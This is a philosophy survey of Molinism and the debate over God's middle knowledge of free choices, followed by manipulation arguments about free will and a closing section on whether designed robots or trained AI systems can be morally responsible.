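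So a critic can drop the requirement that grounds exist now. *Tensed Truthmaker Theory* describes a version of presentism on which some truths about the past do not depend on anything that exists at present. We can change Davison's principle similarly, so that a truth about a person must be explained by what her situation is, was or will be. Craig's example of Napoleon is then no longer an exception, but the counterfactual about the official still is.

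A Molinist may ask why what was or will be the case can make a claim true, but what would be the case cannot. The answer cannot be that past and future things are real in the same way as present things, since presentists deny that. But even presentists distinguish what has happened or will happen from what never happens. What would be the case can make a claim true in the same way only if there is already a fact about what an agent would do, and the critics doubt that there is.

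David Hunt (1990), in *Middle Knowledge*, makes a similar complaint about the argument, used by Otte, that middle knowledge is no more problematic than foreknowledge. He thinks it overlooks significant differences between the two and underestimates the grounding objection. One difference is that foreknowledge can depend on what people are going to do, since God does not need it to decide whether to create them.

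### When the choice is a matter of chance

Suppose that if the official were in C, she would have a 0.7 chance of taking the money and a 0.3 chance of refusing it. Suppose again that C never arises. Theories of counterfactuals differ on whether there is a fact about which she would do.

On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where C arises include some where she takes the money and some where she refuses. Both outcomes are consistent with the laws and with everything that leads up to the choice, so neither requires a larger miracle. The difference in chance does not make either outcome's worlds closer. If it did, it would be false that she might have refused, even though she had a 30 percent chance of refusing. So "she would take it" and "she would refuse" are both false. It is still true that she would either take it or refuse it, because she does one or the other in every closest world.

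This shows what is wrong with a common argument for conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A > C or A > not-C is true. Craig does not accept the principle in general. He sees no reason to think that if Suárez had scratched his head on a certain day in 1582, there would be a fact about whether Freddoso scratched his exactly four hundred years later. But he thinks that the principle holds for free choices in fully specified situations, because someone in such a situation must either do the act or not do it. What follows from this is only:

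C > (she takes it or she does not take it)

Molinists need something stronger:

(C > she takes it) or (C > she does not take it)

Adams credits Diego Álvarez, a Dominican opponent of Suárez, with the closely related point that to contradict a conditional, one has to deny the whole conditional, not just its second half. Specifying the situation in full ensures that the closest worlds have the same history up to the choice, but they can still differ in the choice itself if it is undetermined.

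Van Inwagen made a similar point by imagining that the same situation occurs twice and the agent chooses differently each time. Craig replies that these are two different occasions, and that the agent would do something on each. But if both occasions arise, she actually does something on each, and we cannot infer from this that there is something definite she would have done on an occasion that never arises.

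Lewis's example against conditional excluded middle concerned the composers Verdi, an Italian, and Bizet, a Frenchman. If they had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian, but Verdi might have been French instead. Lewis thought it was false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two Molinist replies. One is that there may be a single closest world, though we cannot tell which it is. The other is that there are two ways for the composers to be compatriots, whereas in a fully described choice only the agent's response can vary. For such choices, Molinists are said to need only bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. But bivalence does not guarantee that either claim about the official is true, since on Lewis's account both are false.

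Stalnaker's theory includes conditional excluded middle. But when several worlds are equally close, he says it is indeterminate which of them the theory selects. A conditional is determinately true only if it is true on every acceptable selection. On each one, the official either takes the money or refuses it, so it is determinately true that she would take it or she would refuse it. But she takes it on some selections and refuses it on others, so neither claim is determinately true by itself.

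Stalnaker's account therefore gives Molinists the principle that one of the two claims holds, and God would know this. But there would be no further fact about which one holds, so God could not have the knowledge that Molinists wanted the principle to support.

According to a third view, there is a fact about how a chancy event would have gone, even if nothing else about the world determines it. John Hawthorne took this possibility seriously in 2005, and Orri Stefánsson has since defended it.

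| View | "She would take it" | "She would refuse it" | One of these two claims is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False | No |
| Stalnaker | Not determinately true | Not determinately true | Yes, but it is indeterminate which |
| Brute facts | True or false | The opposite | Yes |

Some reasons for the third view have nothing to do with God. According to quantum theory, a dropped cup has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. If that happens in some of the closest worlds, then on the simple version of Lewis's account it is false that the cup would have fallen if dropped. Most everyday counterfactuals would be false for the same reason. Lewis later tried to exclude such worlds by counting them as less similar to ours. A believer in brute facts can instead say that the ordinary claim that the cup would have fallen is almost certainly true.

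The third view also fits the way we talk about probabilities. We naturally say that there is a 70 percent chance that the official would have taken the money. If Lewis is right, we should be certain that the claim "she would have taken the money" is false, so we should give it a probability of zero. He can answer that we mean she would have had a 70 percent chance of taking it. The third view lets us take the remark literally, as Mandelkern wants to do with the remark about the wild darts player.

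A brute fact of this kind need not conflict with the chances. It can be a fact that she would take the money even when the past and the laws of nature leave a 0.3 chance that she refuses. Someone who knew the fact could be certain of the outcome, just as someone with reliable news from the future could be certain how a fair coin will land.

Molinists can therefore answer the charge that they invented brute counterfactual facts to save a theological doctrine. But they need more than Hawthorne and Stefánsson do, because their facts must cover people who never exist and must hold before God decides anything. Such facts are still hard to accept, since they make no difference to anything that happens if the situation never arises. Preserving the truth of ordinary claims about cups may not be a good enough reason to accept them, because we could instead accept that those claims are only approximately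 true.

### Making do with "would probably"

Adams thinks we can usually replace "would" with "would probably", as in David's case. Davison says the same about everyday planning, in which we rely on what people will probably do.

Suárez objected that this is not a real alternative. He thought that "Saul would probably besiege the city" could only mean that it is probably true that Saul *would* besiege it, which implies that there is a truth about what he would do. Adams takes the sentence to mean that if David had stayed, facts such as Saul's intentions would have made a siege probable. Those facts would definitely have existed, so the sentence does not require a further fact about whether Saul would have besieged the city. In the official's case, it is true that if she were in C, her chance of taking the money would be 0.7.

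Adams admits that one kind of example bothers him. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of minced beef, and the butcher had some, it seems certain that the butcher would have sold it to him, and he would have done so freely. Adams considers three explanations:

- The butcher would only very probably have sold it, and we ignore the tiny chance that he would have refused.
- His character and desires would have causally determined him to sell it, so he would not have been free in the libertarian sense.
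- His character and desires would have made it certain that he would sell it, but would not have causally determined him to.

Molinists could use the third explanation, and Leibniz's claim that reasons incline without necessitating is close to it. Adams rejects it because he does not understand how character could make an act certain without causing it. He is not entirely happy with the other two explanations either. The first seems good enough. We say that a lottery ticket will certainly lose when we only mean that it has almost no chance of winning, and we may be speaking just as loosely about the butcher.

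Weakening "would" to "would probably" is a much bigger problem for Molinists than for David. Suppose that God's plan depends on a series of free choices, and that each has a 99 percent chance of going as he wants if the earlier ones have. The chance that they all go as he wants is about 37 percent for 100 choices and about 0.004 percent for 1,000, and human history contains far more choices than that. God could respond to each choice as it came, or causally determine some of them, but he could not settle the whole course of history in advance and leave everyone free. If things turned out as he hoped, it would be partly by luck, and Molina's theory was meant to explain how God could govern history without relying on luck.

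The change also affects the problem of evil. If no counterfactuals of freedom are true, God could not have arranged for there to be free people who always do right, so nobody can fairly blame him for not doing so. But Adams thinks it very plausible that if God had acted differently in some ways, free people would *probably* have behaved better on the whole than they have. So the value of freedom might explain why God allows some wrongdoing, but Adams doubts it could explain all of it.

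## Whether counterfactuals of freedom leave the agent in control

Suppose the grounding objection fails and some counterfactuals of freedom are true. Let F be the claim that if the official were in situation C, she would freely take the money. Suppose also that God puts her in C partly because he knows F, and that she takes the money. Critics ask whether she was still able to refuse it. According to *Some Puzzles About Molinist Conditionals* (Koons 2022), William Hasker has pressed this "freedom problem" in a series of works since 1986.

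### Hasker's argument

Hasker first argues that no one brings about the truth of the counterfactuals of freedom about herself. As Merricks explains, Hasker assumes that F is true and that the official freely takes the money in C, then argues that F would have been true even if she had never been in C. If F would have been true without her taking the money, her act does not seem to make it true.

Hasker argues in part that Molinists must treat counterfactuals of freedom as more fundamental features of the world than particular events. Merricks replies in *Replies to Hasker and Zimmerman* that Hasker infers this from God's lack of control over those counterfactuals. By the same reasoning, incompatibilists who reject Molinism but accept F would have to count F as more fundamental than counterfactuals that rest on the laws of nature. So the inference is not a special problem for Molinists.

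Hasker then argues that people who cannot bring about these truths cannot do otherwise. In his example, Elizabeth accepts a research grant in circumstances C.

1. If Elizabeth refused the grant in C, it would follow that she would refuse it if she were in C. That counterfactual is actually false.
2. If someone has the power to bring about P, and P entails Q, and Q is false, then she has the power to bring about Q.
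3. So if Elizabeth has the power to refuse, she has the power to bring about the truth of the counterfactual that she would refuse.
4. She has no power to bring about the truth of any counterfactual of freedom about her.
5. So she has no power to refuse.

A Molinist can answer that "bring about" has two meanings. In the strong sense, Elizabeth brings about a truth only if her act causes it or makes it true. In the weak sense, she needs only counterfactual power over it, like Roy's power over what he would order. Step 3 is correct in the weak sense, because if she refused in C, it would be true that she would refuse there. But Hasker's first argument does not support step 4 in the weak sense, because even if the counterfactuals that are true of her would still have been true had she never been in C, it doesn't follow that they would still have been true had she refused in C.

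### Adams's argument from explanatory priority

Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, thinks that Hasker is probably right, but he wants an argument with fewer disputable premises. He uses the idea that some facts come before others in the order of explanation, whether or not they come earlier in time. Applied to the official, his argument is:

1. If Molinism is true, the truth of F is explanatorily prior to God's decision to create the official.
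2. God's decision to create her is explanatorily prior to her existence.
3. Her existence is explanatorily prior to all her choices and actions.
4. Explanatory priority is transitive, so if one thing is prior to a second and the second is prior to a third, the first is prior to the third.
5. So if Molinism is true, the truth of F is explanatorily prior to her taking the money.
6. The truth of F is strictly inconsistent with her refusing the money in C.
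7. If she takes the money freely, no truth that is strictly inconsistent with her refusing it in C is explanatorily prior to her choosing and acting as she does.
8. So if Molinism is true, she does not take the money freely.

Step 7, which Adams calls the most debatable, expresses the libertarian idea that whatever explains a free act must leave it open for the person not to do it. A Molinist might say that step 7 seems right only because a free act has to help explain any truth that rules out the alternative. If explanations can run in a circle, the official's act could help explain F while F helps explain her act. Adams finds it implausible that her act could help explain something prior even to God's decision to create her. He also argues that the Molinist has replaced the libertarian idea with a weaker requirement that many compatibilists could accept.

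Climenhaga and Rubio (2022) have since developed a similar argument using diagrams in which arrows run from facts to what they help explain and never form a loop.

Craig (1994), in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, objects that "explanatorily prior" means something different in step 1 than in steps 2 and 3. In steps 2 and 3, the later item could not exist without the earlier one. But in step 1, F is at most part of God's reason for creating the official, since he might have created her even if F had been false. Craig compares a couple who decide to have children because they believe any children they had would come to love God. The truth of this belief is prior to their decision, which is prior to the children's existence, which is prior to the children's loving God. Yet Craig says he doesn't understand the claim that the truth of the belief is prior to the children's loving God.

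The claim seems to make sense, because the truth of the belief helps explain why there are any children to love God, but it need not explain why they love him instead of rejecting him. Similarly, F may help explain why the official was in C without explaining why she took the money there. So a Molinist could accept step 5 and deny that this kind of explanation threatens freedom. But F differs from most facts that help explain why someone exists. The fact that the official's parents met also helps explain why she exists, but it is consistent with her refusing the bribe, whereas F together with C is not.

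Craig also replies that step 7 is fatalistic. On his view, the official has the power to refuse, and if she refused, F would not have been true and God would not have known it. This is the counterfactual power that Molinists already claim. It shows how F can rule out her refusing without making her unable to refuse. But it gives no independent reason to think she is able to refuse, because she has counterfactual power over F only if she already has that ability.

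Libertarians may also find it awkward to rely on this power. As Cohen notes in *Molinists (Still) Cannot Endorse the Consequence Argument*, Ken Perszyk argued in 2003 that an argument of the same form as the Consequence Argument applies to counterfactuals of freedom. We can put the fact that C arises in place of the past, and F in place of the laws:

- □((C arises & F) → she takes the money)
- N(C arises & F)
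- So N(she takes the money)

A Molinist will deny the second line, because if she had refused in C, F would have been false. But a compatibilist can say the same about the laws. Edward Wierenga replied that counterfactuals of freedom, properly understood, differ from the laws in a relevant way, and Cohen argues that they do not. The Consequence Argument uses only what the past and the laws entail, so a Molinist who replies that the past and the laws cause what we do, while F causes nothing, needs a different argument for incompatibilism.

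### Adam and Ben

In *If Molinism is true, what can you do?*, Law (2023) imagines that God wants the first person in the Garden of Eden to eat the forbidden fruit freely. Only Adam and Ben would do so. God slightly prefers Adam, so he creates him, and Adam freely eats the fruit. If it had not been true that Adam would eat it, God would have created Ben instead, and Adam would never have existed.

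Law gives two arguments that Adam could not have refrained from eating the fruit. The first compares him with Tim, a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather before the grandfather has any children. It seems that Tim can't do this, because if his grandfather had died young, Tim would never have existed. Law suggests that a person cannot do something if she owes her existence to a fact that would not have held if she had done it. Adam owes his existence partly to the fact that he would eat the fruit, and this fact would not have held if he had refrained.

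The second argument concerns what else would have been different if Adam had refrained from eating the fruit. God would have known beforehand that Adam would refrain, so we need to explain why God would still have put him in the garden. Perhaps Ben would not have eaten it either, or perhaps God would have cared less about whether the first person ate it. If Adam was able to refrain, he therefore had counterfactual power over what Ben or God would do. Law thinks it very implausible that he had either power.

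There is also a strong argument that Adam could have refrained:

1. "The garden" stands for a complete situation, which includes every fact relevant to what Adam is able to do there.
2. The counterfactual about Adam is contingent, so there is a possible world where he is in exactly that situation and does not freely eat the fruit.
3. We can suppose that nobody there would force him to eat, that he likes vegetables as much as fruit, and that he thinks carefully before acting. It is then possible that he freely does something else.
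4. In that world he has the same character and surroundings, and he does not succeed by luck. So he was able to refrain.

The fourth step goes beyond the general claim that a person can do whatever is possible for her. That claim fails for an unfit football fan who might have scored if he had been on the pitch and much fitter. Adam needs no such changes.

One could say that Adam can refrain in one sense but not in another. Similarly, Tim, the time traveler, can kill his grandfather in the sense that he has a gun and knows how to use it, but he can't if we hold fixed the facts his existence depends on. Law answers that Molinists must still say which sense matters for freedom. If they ignore the counterfactuals of freedom when deciding what Adam can do, as they traditionally have, they must explain why his case differs from Tim's.

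Craig accepts that someone in Adam's position cannot choose otherwise. In a 2007 passage that Law quotes, he says the choice is still free because nothing causally determines it. Morriston's *Explanatory Priority and the Counterfactuals of Freedom* (2001) rejects the Molinist Thomas Flint's reply to Robert Adams and offers another. Law lists Morriston among those who have explored dropping the requirement that free agents can do otherwise. Dropping it would avoid the puzzle but depart from Molina's own definition of freedom.

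Alternatively, a Molinist could say that Adam did have counterfactual power over what God would do. Law reports Koons's observation that many Molinist theories already seem to imply that people sometimes have such power. This power is surprising, but it does not mean that Adam could cause God to choose differently.

Law's puzzle arises only for people whom God would not have created if they had been going to choose differently. But Molinists can hardly deny that there could be such people, since they think God uses middle knowledge to decide whom to create.

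### Dust before the Big Bang

Dean Zimmerman argued in 2009 that Molinists have to accept very strange counterfactuals. *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann 2024), a reply in *TheoLogica*, separates two objections in Zimmerman's argument.

The first concerns irrelevant details. Suppose there were specks of dust in a space-time before the Big Bang, which God could arrange in infinitely many patterns. Suppose also that C leaves out the dust, and that C alone does not settle what the official would do. It might still be true that she would freely take the money in C if the dust had been in one pattern, and freely refuse it if the dust had been in another. God could then get her to do either by arranging the dust, even though the dust has no effect on her.

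Zimmerman thinks Molinists must accept that this is possible. They hold that counterfactuals of freedom do not depend on any other facts, such as facts about a person's character. Many of them also seem to assume that any consistent combination of these counterfactuals could have been true. Plantinga's claim that everyone might have suffered from transworld depravity appears to require that assumption.

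Bergmann answers that Molinists can require the situation to be relevant to the choice. On his proposal, a state of the world is irrelevant to what someone would freely do if it is distinct from her mental states and has no effect on them. God cannot control her free choices through anything irrelevant, so he cannot control them through the dust. Bergmann adds that accepting this requirement does not commit Molinists to saying that her mental states make the counterfactual true, so they can still hold that nothing does.

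This answers the example but doesn't explain why the requirement holds. If nothing about the official makes F true, it is unclear why what she would do could not vary with the dust. The requirement also allows other trivial differences to affect what she would do. A fan humming in the permit office slightly affects her mental states, so it might still be true that she would take the money with the fan on and refuse it with the fan off.

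### Getting anyone to do anything

Zimmerman also objects that counterfactuals of freedom could give God too much control. If any consistent combination of them is possible, God might have been able to get every possible person to do any act open to her, just by choosing the right circumstances. Zimmerman thinks nobody would be free under such complete control, though he admits he cannot prove it.

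One of Bergmann's replies is that we don't know that every combination of these counterfactuals is possible, so Molinists need not accept that God could have had this much control. Bergmann concedes that this reply is of limited use, because Molinists may have to admit that, for all they know, God could have had it.

He also denies that complete control over every possible act would be worse than the control all Molinists already accept. In Luke's gospel, Jesus seems to know that a man will freely give up his donkey if the disciples say that the Lord needs it. Zimmerman agrees that this man is free if and only if people under complete control would be, but he concludes that neither would be free. Bergmann concludes that both would be, and he thinks, as Flint does, that the person's counterfactual power supports this conclusion.

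Finally, Bergmann points out that "manipulation" suggests bad motives, which God doesn't have. Zimmerman is an open theist, so he thinks God does not know in advance everything people will freely do. Even on that view, God knows people's motives and weaknesses far better than any parent or con artist does, and could use this knowledge for people's good. Bergmann infers that open theists should not object morally to God having a lot of influence over free acts.

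But Zimmerman's objection is about whether the person is free, and good motives do not settle that. The two kinds of influence also differ, because a con artist can prepare well and still be surprised by his victim, whereas a God with middle knowledge runs no such risk.

### Too few worlds to choose from

Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, raises the opposite worry, that counterfactuals of freedom might leave God with too little control. He might have very few feasible worlds to choose from, or they might all be nearly alike. Rubio calls this providential collapse.

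He first shows how it could happen if the "if" clause of a counterfactual of freedom could be any condition at all. One such condition is that two plus two is four, which holds in every possible world. If conditional excluded middle applies, either the official would take the money under that condition or she would not. Since the condition always holds, God could change what she does only by not creating her. The same reasoning applies to all her other acts, so these counterfactuals would settle her entire life.

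Several counterfactuals can also settle a fact together, as when φ > ψ, ¬φ > χ and χ > ψ entail ψ. Suppose that if the contractor offered a bribe, a colleague would report a bribe. Suppose also that if the contractor did not offer one, his partner would, and that if the partner offered one, the colleague would report a bribe. Then the colleague reports a bribe, whatever God decides.

Most Molinists would reject these examples because the "if" clauses do not describe complete situations. Rubio makes Flint's notion of a complete situation more precise by taking a world's history up to the act and removing just enough that the act no longer follows.

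Rubio then uses a rule from Lewis's logic, that A > C is true whenever A and C are both true. This guarantees a true counterfactual for every free act in the actual world, but not for free acts in other possible worlds. He thinks a full set of true counterfactuals might therefore exist only for worlds where people do exactly what they actually do. God might then be able to choose only things like the number of stars. Molinists could reject the rule, but then there might be too few true counterfactuals to guide God at all.

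Rubio admits he has not proved that a collapse is possible on Flint's theory, but he thinks Molinists have as much reason to accept that it is possible as they have to accept that universal transworld depravity is. If a collapse is possible, God's ability to govern the world depends on counterfactuals he does not control. Rubio objects that this conflicts with divine aseity, the doctrine that God does not depend on anything else for his important attributes.

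The objection is strongest against Molinists who think that God necessarily has detailed control over any world he creates. Bergmann more cautiously allows that, for all we know, God could have faced counterfactuals that gave him no control over any free act. Bergmann calls the true counterfactuals the hand that God was dealt. For someone who accepts that possibility, Rubio's argument mainly raises the question of how much dependence is compatible with being God.

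### An intervener with middle knowledge

Middle knowledge would also help with Frankfurt's cases, because Black would no longer need a sign of what Jones will decide. Bergmann, in *Agent Causation and Responsibility*, says that assuming Molinism lets us construct a counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities without the usual difficulties.

Suppose Black has middle knowledge and wants Jones to vote for Reagan. Black knows that if he left Jones alone in a certain situation, Jones would freely decide to vote for Reagan, so he leaves him alone. If Black had known that Jones would decide to vote for Carter, he would have made Jones vote for Reagan. Black's knowledge guarantees what Jones will decide, but nothing causally determines the decision. A libertarian who accepts Molinism therefore can't use the dilemma about the sign to deny that Jones is responsible.

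A critic of middle knowledge can answer that Black cannot know what Jones would freely do, because no counterfactuals of freedom are true. Or she can grant that some are true and say, with Hasker and Adams, that Jones is then not free, which makes his responsibility as doubtful as if something had determined his decision.

Even a Molinist may deny that this is a counterexample. Flint, in *On Behalf of the PAP-ists*, calls Bergmann's approach clever and novel but rejects it, and Bergmann replied to three of his objections. Jones is in much the same position as Adam in the garden. If Jones had been going to vote for Carter, Black would have intervened, so it seems that Jones could not have voted for Carter. But his actual situation, in which Black leaves him alone, is consistent with his voting for Carter. A Molinist who says that Adam could have refrained should say that Jones had an alternative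 too.

### What middle knowledge leaves unexplained

Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, argues that middle knowledge does not explain how people can be free even though God knows what they will do. He starts from an argument that God's foreknowledge rules out the ability to do otherwise. Suppose that God believed long ago that the official would take the money on Friday. God cannot be mistaken, so she takes it in every possible world where he had that belief. If she is able to do only what is consistent with the actual past, she is unable to refuse.

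Other views reject some part of this argument. Open theists typically deny that God had the belief. Followers of Boethius place God outside time, so that he doesn't believe anything *before* Friday. Ockhamists say that God's past belief is partly about Friday, so it isn't fixed in the way other facts about the past are. Some compatibilists say that even facts wholly about the past need not be fixed.

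Molinism by itself does none of these things. It says that when God puts the official in C, he already knows what she would freely do there. Molinists think that acting freely requires the ability to do otherwise, so they assume that she can have this ability even though God knows what she will do. The argument about God's past belief was meant to show that she can't. Fischer compares God to someone choosing among films he has already seen. Once he has chosen one, he knows what will happen in it. The comparison shows how God could have foreknowledge, but not how the official could do anything other than what he foreknows.

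Fischer regards Molinism as an elegant account of providence, but he argues that Molinists need to look outside their theory for an answer to the argument. Molina held that God is outside time, but one can believe that without believing in middle knowledge.

In correspondence with Fischer, Bergmann suggested that the past is fixed only where it does not depend on what we do now. On this view, God's past belief that the official would take the money depends on her taking it, but past deterministic causes of her act would not. Someone could then hold that freedom is compatible with foreknowledge but not with determinism. Fischer objects that if the past is fixed because it is over and done with, God's past beliefs should be fixed too.

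Molinists face a further difficulty in using Bergmann's suggestion. On their account, God knows that the official will take the money because he knows F and has decided to put her in C. If Adams is right that F is explanatorily prior to her act, then her act does not explain God's belief, and Bergmann's reason for treating that belief differently from a deterministic cause no longer applies.

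## Agents made to choose as they do: manipulation, design and training

Zimmerman objected to Molinism that nobody would be free if God could get anyone to do anything. Incompatibilists make a similar objection to compatibilism, using imaginary people whom someone has manipulated or designed to make a certain choice. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of these manipulation arguments:

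1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for what he does.
2. There is no difference relevant to freedom or responsibility between him and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

To make the second premise plausible, the stories give the manipulated person everything compatibilists usually require for responsibility. For example, he responds to reasons and endorses the desires he acts on. A compatibilist must either accept that he is responsible or find another requirement that he doesn't meet.

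### Professor Plum and Ernie

Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill a man called White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions.

1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain remotely. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
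2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning is often, though not always, egoistic. They intended this to lead him to kill White in his present circumstances.
3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society, which gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum lives in an ordinary deterministic world and develops the same tendencies without any manipulators.

Most people judge that Plum is not responsible in the first case. Pereboom then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects Plum's responsibility. It seems irrelevant, for instance, whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds or forty years before the decision. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility in all four cases is that factors beyond his control causally determined his decision.

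In Mele's example, Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote would grow into someone who will bring the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman, and it develops into Ernie, who thirty years later deliberates rationally and does what Diana planned. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. If Ernie is not responsible for his act, it is hard to see why Bernie would be responsible for his.

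Stephen Kearns asks what the manipulation contributes to such arguments. If the manipulation itself removes responsibility, then ordinary people differ from the victim, because nobody manipulates them, and the second premise is false. If it does not, we should be able to leave it out and the person should still seem not to be responsible. Kearns describes determined people whom nobody has manipulated, and they do not seem to lack responsibility. An incompatibilist can reply that a manipulator only makes us notice determining causes that we usually overlook.

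Some manipulated people seem not to be responsible even though nothing determines their choice. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's about a gentle woman called Paru, who dislikes her twin neighbours. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a killer. The next day, the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or fall unconscious, and she kills one of them. This suggests that determinism does not fully explain why people seem not to be responsible when someone transforms their values in adulthood. But De Marco and Cyr know of only one indeterministic case in which the manipulator designs the person from the start, and they think such a case is hard to make convincing. Mele's Ernie, who is designed from the start in a deterministic world, is therefore a more specific challenge to compatibilists.

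### Accepting that the victims may be responsible

Compatibilists who reject the first premise give a hard-line reply. Frankfurt gives the most direct version. He thinks it does not matter where a person's motives came from as long as she identifies with them, so a manipulator could create a morally free agent.

McKenna starts from Pereboom's last case, in which Plum lives in an ordinary deterministic world, and works backwards. Someone undecided about compatibilism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, so she should be agnostic. If Pereboom is right that neighbouring cases do not differ in any way that matters, she should be agnostic about the first case too. This would prevent Pereboom from assuming that Plum is not responsible, though it does not show that Plum is.

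One might answer that a firm judgment about the first case should count for more than the lack of one about the last. McKenna replies that our intuitions developed along with our ordinary practices and are unreliable in such extreme situations. He also points to real people whose values change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control, such as some new parents and religious converts. We usually still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

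Others suggest that we blame the manipulator and wrongly infer that the victim is blameless. But many people would still hesitate to blame Plum if an electromagnetic storm, rather than a manipulator, had changed his brain in the same way. Fischer thinks that we hesitate because Plum lacks autonomy, but that responsibility does not require autonomy.

A more moderate reply is that Plum is responsible but less blameworthy than usual, because doing the right thing was especially hard for him. Patrick Todd argues that this is all incompatibilists need. If Ernie is even slightly less blameworthy because of how he came to exist, and ordinary determined people are like him in every relevant way, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney answer that compatibilists can accept this conclusion. They seem to be right, since people who deserve less blame can still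 be responsible.

### Looking for a relevant difference

A soft-line reply accepts that the victim is not responsible and rejects the second premise. One such reply appeals to bypassing. Mele imagines Sally, who is so gentle that her character leaves no room for a desire to hurt anyone seriously. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who deliberately made himself cruel. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits all her values, and kills him. Sally does not seem responsible for the killing, even though Chuck, whose values are now similar to hers, seems responsible for his murders. The psychologists bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, including her ability to assess her values and keep or change them accordingly.

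Bypassing alone does not remove responsibility. Mele's Carl has given up snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him a resistible urge to eat one about once a day, and he gives in about 5 percent of the time. He still seems responsible for eating the snacks. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, therefore uses a more demanding condition from Mele's later work. Roughly, a person is not directly responsible for an act if all of these are true:

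1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, and without her consent, a process that bypassed her capacities suddenly and radically changed her values, so that the act became attractive.
4. The change left her unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Luther could do no other, or able to do so only because of other values that the change gave her.

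Sally meets all four conditions, but Carl and Ernie do not. Ernie does not meet them because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana made the zygote. Mele thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible.

Those who want to excuse Ernie can appeal to his relation to Diana. Robyn Repko Waller argues that a person deserves less blame if someone else intended her to perform the act and intervened to bring it about. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias ask which cause of an act is most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. When someone travels home, that cause is normally her own decision to go. In Ernie's case it is Diana's intention, since she would have made a different zygote if circumstances had required it. Views that require a manipulator face a difficulty because a storm, which has no intentions, could do to Sally exactly what the psychologists did.

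### Radio signals with no one behind them

Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views with a case called Machine Induction. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals give him his character and values and prompt particular thoughts, but he thinks like an ordinary person and meets the compatibilist conditions. He kills White under the signals' influence. Liu sees no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and concludes that Plum is responsible.

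Liu also thinks the case presents a dilemma for those who appeal to bypassing. If they say that Plum is not responsible because the signals bypassed his capacities, they must say the same about everyone in a deterministic world. If they say that he is responsible, we can replace the machine with a person who sends the same signals, and they must then accept that a manipulated Plum is responsible too.

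De Marco answers that Liu's description covers at least two cases. In the strong one, the signals suddenly overturn Plum's values, as the psychologists overturned Sally's. Plum is not responsible, but it does not follow that ordinary people are not responsible, because determinism does not stop them from having and using capacities to assess their values. In the weak one, the signals only prompt Plum to think about his situation in a certain way, as a provoking remark from a friend might. He is responsible, and would be even if a person had sent the signals. De Marco suggests that a change between these extremes might reduce responsibility without removing it.

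This is a good answer for signals that alter values Plum already has. De Marco also considers a lifetime of signals, but in his versions each signal still changes existing values, radically or slightly. In Liu's story, the signals seem to have formed Plum's character from the start. If so, there may be no existing values for them to override, and Plum would be more like Ernie than Sally.

### Robots and their engineers

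In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers could build robots with every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and critical reflection on values. They argue that these robots would still lack autonomy, and therefore responsibility, because of how they got those capacities. Other philosophers who deny that robots can be morally responsible often point to a missing capacity, such as emotion, which engineers then promise to build.

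Hakli and Mäkelä's argument uses Mele's earlier account of what makes a value authentically one's own. On this account, a value is not authentic if the agent is compelled to have it, and she is compelled only if she cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Mele allows that an agent could have compelled values from the beginning. Suppose a devil created a man with values that the man could never give up. The devil would not have bypassed the man's capacities, since the man had none yet, but the man would still be compelled to have those values. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. A robot may learn to behave in ways its designers could not predict, but it needs a goal, such as a reward function to maximise, before it will do or learn anything. Other agents choose this goal, and the robot cannot abandon it. By contrast, a soldier's son who adopted his tyrannical father's values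 and became a mercenary might later reject them and become a peace activist.

This argument has two problems. First, babies are also born with drives they did not choose and mostly cannot get rid of, such as hunger, and these guide what they learn. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot distinguish the robot's goal from a baby's hunger by saying that an agent gave the robot its goal, because they hold that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Second, in reply to Liu, De Marco points out that Mele's account of authentic values does not imply that people are responsible only for acts that come from such values.

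A trained agent does not always have its reward function as a goal. In many systems only the training program uses the reward function, and the finished model can run without it. The model may have acquired other dispositions, but the developers' choices still helped produce them, so the question becomes how training did so.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares design to covert manipulation. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what she wants. If X secretly blocks all of Y's options except those that harm Z, Y may still be responsible for choosing one, because she may really want to harm Z. If X instead manipulates Y's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks a machine's design works in the second way, because it supplies the beliefs and desires the machine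 acts on. Companies are also designed, but their human members bring their own values.

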